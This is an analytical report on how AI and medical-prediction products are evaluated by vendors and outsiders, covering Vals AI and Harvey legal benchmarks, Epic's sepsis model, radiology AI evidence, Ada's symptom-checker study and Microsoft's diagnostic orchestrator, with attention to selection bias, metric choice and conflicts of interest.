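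The grading was better than in the first study. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing where it came from, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the total, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Counsel Stack came first on all three criteria.

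ChatGPT, a general chatbot, was 80% accurate, the same as the average for the specialist products. The specialists scored six points higher on sources, which Vals attributed to their access to proprietary databases. The tie in accuracy is uncomfortable for a company that charges law firms for such a database.

None of the three largest legal research companies appeared in the report. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise AI tools. This objection has some merit, because Vals sent each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up and none of the products' special workflows, and acknowledges that lawyers don't research this way. But the three specialist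 products that stayed in the study faced the same restriction.

LexisNexis's absence is harder to explain by the test's design. In February it had withdrawn from every task except legal research, so that was the only task on which readers could still expect a score. Neither report published a score for Lexis+ AI.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* says that at least one "big player" took part and then kept its results private. The company may have been vLex. The article suggests that a famous brand has more to lose from a comparison than a start-up, even if it falls short by only 1%. It also mentions a common complaint about the delay between testing and publication, but says that this delay, about three months, affected all the vendors equally.

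The first report listed withdrawals by company and task. The second said only that the vendors who had originally signed up for legal research "chose not to be included", so readers had to learn their names from journalists.

### How honest grading can give a biased table

Suppose eight products would each score 75% on an unlimited number of questions. A real test has a limited number, so the measured scores vary by chance, with a standard error of, say, three points. If each vendor withdraws when it scores below 75%, about four products remain, and their average score is about 77.4%. The published average is then more than two points too high, even though the grading was fair. If the products also differ in quality, withdrawals tend to remove the weaker ones, which moves the published average further from the market average.

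The lawyers in a baseline have no right to withdraw, so if they also scored 75% in this example, they would appear to trail the AI products by 2.4 points. The gaps in the October report are five to nine points, too large for chance withdrawals of this size to explain. The finding that AI beat the lawyers is probably sound for the four products in the table, but a law firm can't infer much from it about Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, which the firm is more likely to be using.

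Treating a missing score as a bad one doesn't work well in practice. A vendor can have an innocent reason to leave a benchmark, such as a new version of its product or a test that doesn't suit it, and buyers can't tell which reasons are genuine. If all buyers did assume the worst, any vendor with a decent result would want to publish it, and only those with the worst results would stay silent.

The right to withdraw also encourages vendors to enter their products. Vals needs vendors' permission and technical access, and its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compared recruiting them to a "diplomatic mission". The February report was the first public evaluation of Harvey's assistant. Thomson Reuters, which had repeatedly refused the Stanford team access to its Westlaw tool, allowed Vals to publish four CoCounsel scores. Without the right to withdraw, some of these results might not exist. Requiring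 Vals to name every product that entered, including those that left, would harm vendors much less than forced publication and would show readers which results are missing.

Participants could also use their rivals' absence in advertising. Alexi (2025) announced that an "independent benchmark" had validated its performance, and pointed out three times that other companies had chosen not to be tested. It correctly reported its own accuracy of 80% against the lawyers' 71%, but did not mention that ChatGPT had also scored 80%, or that Counsel Stack had beaten it on every criterion. It did compare itself with ChatGPT on citations, where it was ahead, and on failures to respond, where it said ChatGPT's rate was four times higher. Those rates came from eight questions for ChatGPT and two for Alexi, out of about 200. On some of the eight, ChatGPT said it could not find the source and then answered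 anyway, and the graders gave it partial credit.

### Who pays Vals AI

Both reports disclose that Vals "has a customer relationship with one or more of the participants", but neither names the customers. The October report had only four participants, so at least a quarter of them were customers. Readers who want to examine customers' scores more carefully can't tell which scores those are.

Vals has raised money from investors and earns revenue from companies that use its tests. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced a $40 million investment, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that valued Vals at $400 million. Sacra's *Vals AI* lists an earlier $5 million from investors including Sequoia and Bloomberg Beta. According to Krishnan, large companies use Vals to choose AI models and to measure their own products against the best ones. Vals also sells a tool that turns a company's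 code into a custom benchmark. Krishnan reports that revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, but does not say how much comes from companies whose products or models Vals ranks.

In *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the company's lead investor calls Vals an "independent scorekeeper" and compares it to credit rating agencies and auditors. Rating agencies and auditors usually take payment from the companies they assess, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Vals has a strong commercial reason to be accurate, because its business depends on people trusting its scores. But it also needs vendors to keep coming back, and they can leave if they dislike their scores.

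People also move between evaluators and vendors. Tara Waters, who led the February 2025 project and was still working with Vals that October, joined Harvey in March 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hires Tara Waters* (2026). She had earlier helped the law firm Ashurst adopt Harvey's product. Nothing suggests that these ties affected Harvey's scores, and specialists in a small field have often worked with several of its companies. Still, a job at a tested company is a possible future benefit for an evaluator, and a disclosure of current customers does not cover it.

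### Tests that sellers write

A vendor that writes its own benchmark decides what to test and whether to publish, so it doesn't need a right to withdraw. Harvey has written several, including BigLaw Bench: Research, which selects problems that leading models fail. This is reasonable, because a benchmark that every model passes can't show which is better. But the selection lowers the scores of the models Harvey used to choose the problems, so it can make equally able models look unequal, as in the example from Wohnig and colleagues. A fair comparison would leave those models out or test every system on fresh problems.

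In May 2026 Harvey released a much larger test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. It tests agents, which are AI systems that work through a job in many steps using tools such as file search. For each task, the agent gets a short instruction, like a partner's note to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find clauses in the target's contracts that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion is whether the memo mentions that an exclusive license would become non-exclusive, and another is whether it adds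 up the financial exposure.

A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report finding eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since a missed risk could change the deal. That is a good argument for risks, but the rubrics also include formatting choices, so a formatting mistake fails the task just as a missed contract does.

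Under the rule, a small error rate on individual criteria can cause an agent to fail most tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, and the criteria are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.95^57, or about 5%. The probability rises to about 32% at 98% per criterion and about 56% at 99%. An improvement of four percentage points per criterion can therefore take an agent from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time.

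The first scores Harvey published were low. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first, completing 7.1% of tasks, and that GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%. The results compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether the models are far below human level. In Vals's first study, lawyers tied for first place on chronologies, passing 80.2% of about 12 checks per chronology. If those checks were independent, the lawyers would have produced a perfect chronology only about 7% of the time.

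Harvey has a conflict of interest here even though it tested other companies' models. It sells a product that uses several models and adds its own legal software, so it benefits if customers believe no model is good enough alone. Grupen and colleagues concluded that "no single model is a silver bullet" and that the best legal agents would use several. Their main evidence was that a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas.

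Using several models may be the best approach, but the evidence is too thin to establish that. Later testers received a hidden set of 120 tasks, and Harvey's May percentages fit a set of that size. GPT-5.5's 2.1% would then mean two or three completed tasks in total, so its first place in one of the groups would rest on three tasks at most.

Thomson Reuters used a very different measure for its own benchmark, CoCoBench, reporting that its product beat the expert reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. This figure doesn't separate ties from losses on the remaining tasks. If the product won 20 tasks, it could have lost the other 30, in which case the expert won more often, or tied 25 and lost 5, in which case the product did. A win rate also doesn't show how serious the product's errors were when it lost, or whether a competitor would have won more often. With only 50 tasks, the margin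 of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

Harvey's strict rule produced a low score for other companies' models, and Thomson Reuters' comparison produced a favorable result for a product the company sells. Both measures are defensible, but each suits the company that chose it.

### Outsiders run Harvey's benchmark

There is a good case for letting vendors build tests like LAB. Its rubrics contain about 75,000 criteria, and few universities could pay lawyers to write that many. Harvey also published the code and part of the data, which has let several other organizations run the test.

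Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported results for 28 models, 13 of which completed no tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, used its own agent software, with a Gemini model as the judge. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives another set of scores, but Mercor is less independent because it helped Harvey build training data. The most recent run is Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which mostly follows Harvey's own set-up.

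| Who ran the test | Results from | Best model | Tasks completed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | not given |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Mercor | undated | Claude Opus 5 | 17.8% | not given |
| Vals AI | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |

The set-ups differ, so the table doesn't measure progress exactly. But the outside runs support Harvey's finding that models meet most criteria and still complete few tasks, so Harvey does not seem to have invented the difficulty. Models that appear in more than one run often have similar scores. Claude Fable 5 completed 14.2% of tasks for Artificial Analysis and 14.4% for Mercor, where GPT-5.5 scored 4.1%.

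If Gemini 4 Argon met each of 57 criteria independently 96.3% of the time, it would complete about 12% of tasks, less than half the share it actually completed. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, leaving others with none. This is better for a law firm than evenly spread errors, provided the firm can tell in advance which tasks are safe.

The order of the models is much less certain. With 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points, and the top five models in the Vals run are within four points of each other. Set-up may also affect the order, since Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 5% of tasks in the Vals run, although the earlier Fable 5 had led the Artificial Analysis run. Vals used OpenAI and Anthropic models as judges, and the top models came from Google and Meta, so bias toward models from the judges' own companies doesn't explain the ranking.

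Outside testing also exposed faults. Vals found that the software dropped tracked changes when it passed documents to the judges, so they couldn't see what an agent had inserted or deleted. Vals fixed this, and Harvey accepted the correction. Harvey later removed 17 criteria from the hidden set that no agent could have met. These were a tiny share of the set's several thousand criteria, but under the all-or-nothing rule, up to 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, may have been impossible to pass in the earlier runs.

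Artificial Analysis also changed the scoring, and its leaderboard now gives zero for any task in which the agent makes a material hallucination. This closes a gap in the original design, because a rubric that mostly lists what a memo should contain can pass a memo that also includes an invented fact. Lawyers have been sanctioned for such errors.

LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) warned that Harvey's team had decided what counts as good legal work, in consultation with partners including AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cited Houfu Ang, who argues that legal companies' open-source projects are often for show, because almost nobody outside the company maintains them. The correction from Vals, an outside contributor, is a small counterexample, but Harvey still writes the hidden tasks that produce the official scores, and outsiders can't inspect them.

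This became more important when Harvey tested its own model, Harvey Tenet, on its own benchmark, LAB. Tenet is a version of the open model Kimi K3 that Harvey trained further on about 1,750 tasks built like those in LAB. The training rewarded it for meeting criteria, with a bonus for meeting all of them. Harvey says Tenet completes almost twice as many hidden LAB tasks as the original Kimi K3 and places second on the benchmark. Harvey ran Tenet itself and took the other models' scores from Vals.

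Training on similar tasks is legitimate, and it should make the model more useful if LAB resembles legal work. The hidden tasks offer some protection against memorization. But Tenet has had far more training on this format and style of rubric than a general model is likely to have had, so its rank on LAB probably overstates its advantage on legal work that looks different. Harvey reports the best score of any model on a related test of contract work, but it wrote the test and produced all the scores.

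Benchmarks that Harvey didn't write would provide better evidence. Harvey reports that Tenet also beats Kimi K3 on APEX Agents, a Mercor test that includes corporate law, and says Tenet was not trained on it. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own agent software and used Mercor's published scores for the other models. Harvey discloses in an appendix that the same software raised the original Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so nearly nine points of any lead over the published Kimi score could come from the software rather than the training.

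## Epic's sepsis model and the evidence behind commercial medical AI

Outside researchers can rarely test a legal AI product on its customers' own work. They have a better chance in medicine, because a hospital that runs a prediction model also keeps records of what happened to its patients. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, reported that its model predicted sepsis fairly well. In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan checked the model against records from their own hospital and found that it did much worse there.

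In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard for doctors to recognize as it develops, so an accurate warning would be valuable.

### How the model spread

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The software uses the health record to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it about every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

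Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked. It came as part of Epic's record system, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used, according to Healthcare Innovation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had also given health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms. A hospital that takes such a payment has its own conflict of interest if it then evaluates the model.

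### Epic's figure and Michigan's figure

Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. At 0.76, the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% of the time. AUC measures only this ranking. A hospital can't use it alone to work out how many cases the alerts will catch or how many alerts will be false, because those also depend on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is. Tech Brew (2021) misread an AUC of 0.63 when it wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time".

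The 0.63 comes from Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. External validation means testing a model on data from a site that wasn't involved in building it. The team examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The published figures are enough to reconstruct most of what happened. In the table, "on time" means the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours after.

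| Hospitalizations | Model alerted | Model did not alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, antibiotics on time | 660 | about 1,030 |
| Sepsis, antibiotics not on time | 183 | about 680 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

The most useful alerts are those for patients whom clinicians would otherwise have treated too late. Epic's model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model caught 7% of the cases clinicians missed, which understates its performance. Clinicians were late in treating roughly 870 patients, and the model caught about 21% of them. But staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for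 each of the 183 patients.

### Sepsis as a billing code

Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing is a problematic measure because hospitals and departments bill differently and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis altogether.

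If nobody recognizes a patient's sepsis, nobody bills for it, so an evaluation based on billing codes treats the patient as not having had it. A low score from the model then counts as correct, and a high score counts as a false alarm. The evaluation therefore leaves out many of the sepsis cases where a warning would have helped most and keeps those that clinicians found without help. The cases it keeps are probably also easier for the model to detect, because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs that show up in the health record.

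It is unclear how much this choice raised Epic's AUC, but the definition of sepsis can make a large difference. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of the model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. With the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.94 using a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 using one common in research, and 0.85 using the CDC's. None of these definitions relies on billing codes, so the study doesn't measure the effect of Epic's original choice, but a vendor that picked among them after seeing the results could report an AUC up to 0.09 higher without changing the product.

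### Warnings that come after the doctor has acted

Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treating the patient. A test that counts such late scores gives the model credit for a judgment the doctor had already made.

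An invented example with five patients shows the effect. A common way to calculate the AUC is to take each patient's highest score.

| Invented patient | Sepsis | Highest score before a doctor acted | Highest score during the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 20 |
| B | yes | 7 | 45 |
| C | no | 2 | 2 |
| D | no | 5 | 5 |
| E | no | 8 | 8 |

Pairing each of the two patients with sepsis, A and B, with each of the three without makes six pairs. Using only the early scores, the model correctly ranks A above C, and B above C and D. That is three of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Then doctors order antibiotics for A and B, and both patients' scores jump. Using the scores from the whole stay, the model ranks all six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1. At a threshold of 6, it also appears to have caught both cases, but the alert for A came after the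 doctor had started treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with real patients in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
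| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until a clinician first ordered a sepsis-related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 2021 figure of 0.63 corresponds to the middle row, so it arguably still overstated the model's performance. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria. Before that first order, the model did no better than guessing.

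The bottom row may understate how useful the alerts are. Doctors often order a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can indicate sepsis) as a precaution, and an alert between the test and treatment could still help. When Kamran and colleagues counted predictions until the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55. Early prediction is also harder for any model, because the record contains less information. To allow for this, they built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This rough comparison suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47 came from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors did.

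### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up, skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, and picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. TechTarget also quotes Epic's claim that the model can identify patients up to four hours before clinicians do.

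The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen it for alerts, so it was not hypothetical. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The point about the 183 patients is fair, but a hospital would need enough staff to check 38 alerts for each of them.

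Epic also pointed to hospitals where deaths had fallen. If the studies behind it are sound, this is better evidence than AUC, because hospitals use the model to save lives. But Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic cited a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health in South Carolina, and a month later Epic gave Becker's a figure of 22%. Both could describe the same result if the first figure was in percentage points. For example, a fall from 18% of sepsis patients dying to 14% is a drop of four points, or 22%. A hospital that saw only the 4% figure would get a very different impression of the model from one that saw only the 22% figure.

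Singh's comments were more conciliatory than the headlines. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. He also asked people on Twitter not to gloat at Epic's expense.

Readers could have judged the definition only if they had seen how Epic tested the model. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency", but customers' access doesn't help outside researchers. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) quotes the Michigan team's complaint about "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

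### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Epic said it had started work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Hospitals can train the new model on their own patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ damage.

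This time Epic's own figures held up. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as its source for those figures, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version therefore seems to have largely fixed the first one's worst fault.

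Epic had the same financial interest in both versions, so that alone can't explain why its first figure was so much less reliable than its second. The change of definition probably explains some of the difference. Chance differences between the hospitals may explain more, because when Wong and colleagues ran the old version on the same patients, its AUC was 0.65 at one health system and 0.84 at another. An earlier study of nine hospitals had also found large differences. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may therefore have been hard to predict at Michigan.

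*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from tests of the new version at three Boston-area hospitals. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluated with one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when its predictions were evaluated hour by hour, as a doctor would experience them.

| Study of the second version | Encounters | Trained on local patients | AUC, one score per stay | AUC, individual predictions |
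|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | yes | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | no | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The columns differ because using one score per stay makes the model look more accurate. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before it began, so they didn't count any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those patients left within five hours and had little time to set off an alarm. With the hourly method, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

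Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, useful alert.

Tuttle and colleagues' AUC of 0.62 is well below the other two studies' results for individual predictions. One likely reason is that the Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, without local training. Another may be that the researchers calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so predicting higher risk early in a stay, when most sepsis starts, did not raise the model's score.

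The mix of patients also affects the AUC. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and the model can easily rank them below the sepsis patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. This may partly explain why Wong and colleagues found the highest AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less.

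Even with these AUCs, most alerts are false. When Wong and colleagues set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. On Epic's advice, they left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because early scores without one are unreliable. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%.

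Sepsis-3 only partly fixes the problem with billing codes. It dates infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated still doesn't count as a case. None of these three studies tested whether the new version saves lives. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### How much independent evidence other products have

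Epic's model has had unusually close scrutiny because so many hospitals use it. Most medical AI products have had much less. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 AI products for reading medical images, all with the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in Europe. They found no papers on 64 of the products and 237 papers on the other 36. Of those papers, 116 (49%) were independent, meaning that the vendor had helped neither to fund nor to write them.

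Most of the papers measured how accurately the software worked on its own. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence about anything beyond that, such as whether the software changed a radiologist's diagnosis, helped patients or saved money. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that evidence of accuracy may be enough for a product that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take, but a product meant to change treatment needs more evidence.

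The amount of evidence has since grown, but the independent share has not. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the count for 173 products on sale in March 2023 and found that 66% had at least one paper. Part of the increase came from older products gaining papers over time, as the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81% among the 85 products in both counts. Of the 421 papers new to the second count, 45% were independent, compared with 49% earlier, a difference that could easily be chance.

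These percentages describe papers, so they don't show how many products have no independent evidence. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* reviewed 21 products for detecting broken bones and found independent peer-reviewed publications for only seven. Eight of those 18 publications are listed under one company, Gleamer. For most of the products, the evidence was what the vendor had supplied to get certified.

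None of these reviews compares the accuracy reported in vendor-linked papers with that in independent ones, and there doesn't seem to be a good study that does so across commercial medical AI. Researchers have compared company-funded drug trials with others, but the same comparison would be harder for medical AI. Averaging the AUCs in each group could mislead badly, since Kamran and colleagues, working independently of Epic, got both 0.87 and 0.47 for the same model at the same hospital. A fair comparison would need to match the product, the patients, the definition of the disease and the timing of the predictions. One way would be to repeat a vendor's test exactly on another hospital's records, and then change one design choice at a time.

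## Diagnostic AI tested by the companies that build it

Epic's sepsis model screens hospital patients for one disease. Other companies build AI that suggests diagnoses for any patient, and they often test it against doctors. The company chooses the patients and the conditions under which the doctors work, and both choices can greatly affect the result. Ada Health, Microsoft and OpenAI made these choices very differently in their studies.

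### Ada's ranking of symptom checkers

A symptom checker is an app that asks about a user's symptoms, suggests possible conditions and advises how urgently to seek care. In *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020), the company Ada tested its own symptom checker and seven others on 200 written cases. Seven British general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed the same cases by telephone. The GPs included the correct diagnosis in their top three suggestions 82.1% of the time on average. Ada's app did so 70.5% of the time, and the next best app, Buoy, 43.0%.

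Ada Health paid for the study, and 16 of the 17 authors had worked for the company, consulted for it or owned part of it. Three doctors wrote the cases. Two were Ada employees, and the third, Jean Challiner, has had consultancy contracts with Ada, although the paper calls Challiner independent. The three doctors based 64 cases on real calls to NHS Direct, a former British health advice line, and made up the other 136. Three outside GPs from Challiner's professional network then revised the cases and decided the correct diagnoses.

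An Ada employee might unintentionally describe symptoms in the terms that Ada's app uses. To check for this, Gilbert and colleagues compared results on the made-up cases with results on those from NHS Direct. Ada did substantially better on the made-up cases, but so did the GPs, by 11.7 percentage points. The made-up cases were probably just clearer. Still, some apps didn't show this pattern, and Mediktor did moderately better on the NHS cases, so the wording may have helped Ada a little.

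The data entry and grading were better protected against favoritism. Eight GPs who had never worked for Ada typed randomly assigned cases into randomly assigned apps. Other doctors, who didn't know where each suggestion came from, judged whether it matched the correct diagnosis. Favoritism at these stages is therefore unlikely to explain Ada's 27.5-point lead.

The way the study counted refusals mattered more. Some apps don't accept young children or pregnant women, and some don't suggest a condition when the symptoms are severe. In the headline comparison, Gilbert and colleagues counted every case without a suggestion as a failure. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, leaves those cases out.

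| App | Cases with a suggestion | Correct in top three, all cases | Correct in top three, answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% |

When refused cases are excluded, Babylon moves from sixth place to second, and Ada's lead over it shrinks from 38.5 points to nine. Babylon answered only 103 cases, so chance could plausibly explain a nine-point gap. Those cases may also have been easier than the ones it refused.

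Gilbert and colleagues argue that users need to know how many kinds of patients an app covers as well as how accurate it is. That is reasonable for someone choosing an app for a whole family, but an adult who isn't pregnant and wants the app only for themselves doesn't need it to cover babies or pregnancy. The paper calculates accuracy both with and without the cases an app didn't assess, but its abstract gives numbers only for the calculation that includes them, which favors Ada. Paxton AI, a legal AI company, by contrast left abstentions out of its accuracy figure.

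An earlier study of Mediktor in a Spanish emergency department also used the formula that favors apps covering few conditions, leaving out patients whose condition the app didn't cover. It reported that the app's top three suggestions included the right diagnosis for 75.4% of the remaining patients. Gilbert and colleagues recalculated this as 63.0% of all patients. In their own study, Mediktor scored 36.0%, and they don't know why it did so much worse.

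When scoring urgency advice, Gilbert and colleagues excluded the cases an app refused to answer, which helped Ada's rivals. Symptomate gave safe advice in 97.8% of the cases it answered, while Ada and the GPs both scored 97.0%. The study defined "safe" generously. Urgency was rated on a six-level scale from calling an ambulance to staying at home, and an app's advice counted as safe unless it was more than one level too relaxed. An app that sent every user to the emergency department would have scored 100%. The paper does report separately how often each app was too cautious.

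In an email to MedCity News (2020), Ada's clinical evaluation director, Stephen Gilbert, defended the study as a fair comparison and said that independent experts at University College London and Brown University had reviewed it. The paper names only one person from Brown, Hamish Fraser, who took no money from Ada but helped plan the study and co-wrote the paper.

Outside evidence supports Ada's lead over other apps better than it supports the 70.5%. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* mentions a study by Ceney and colleagues, independent of Ada, in which the app also did well. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, 437 patients used both apps themselves. Ada suggested an identical or plausible diagnosis significantly more often than Symptoma, but both fell well short of the hospital doctors' final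 diagnoses. That was a tough standard, since doctors can examine patients and order tests. However, 26% of the patients asked staff for help using Ada, a problem that a study in which GPs use the app can't detect.

A symptom assessment app can give different advice on the same written case depending on who enters it. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance* (2022) found only moderate agreement (kappa 0.48) between the advice different users received on how urgently the patient should seek care, and recommended testing with real patients instead of written cases. According to *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?*, Ada's website called its product "the most accurate symptom assessment app". The company's study supports this claim in a comparison of eight apps, but it did not choose the apps systematically, and doctors entered the symptoms.

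### Microsoft's hard cases and restricted doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, introduced the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading theory, and a third watches the cost. The most accurate version ran several panels on OpenAI's o3 model and combined their answers, solving 85.5% of the cases. Human doctors in the study solved 20%, whereas the GPs in Ada's study got 82% of their cases right.

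The 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of difficult diagnoses for teaching. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied only the information requested, and invented plausible results for tests that the published case did not mention. This format is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the participant has to decide what to find out.

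OpenAI's o3 also graded the final diagnoses, including those from the system built on o3. Studies of self-preference suggest this could bias the grades, but Microsoft checked for it by having its in-house physicians regrade 56 diagnoses from the orchestrator and 56 from doctors. They disagreed with o3 on whether a diagnosis was correct in only five cases, and in four of these they thought o3 had been too strict, so biased grading can't explain a gap of 65 points.

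| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
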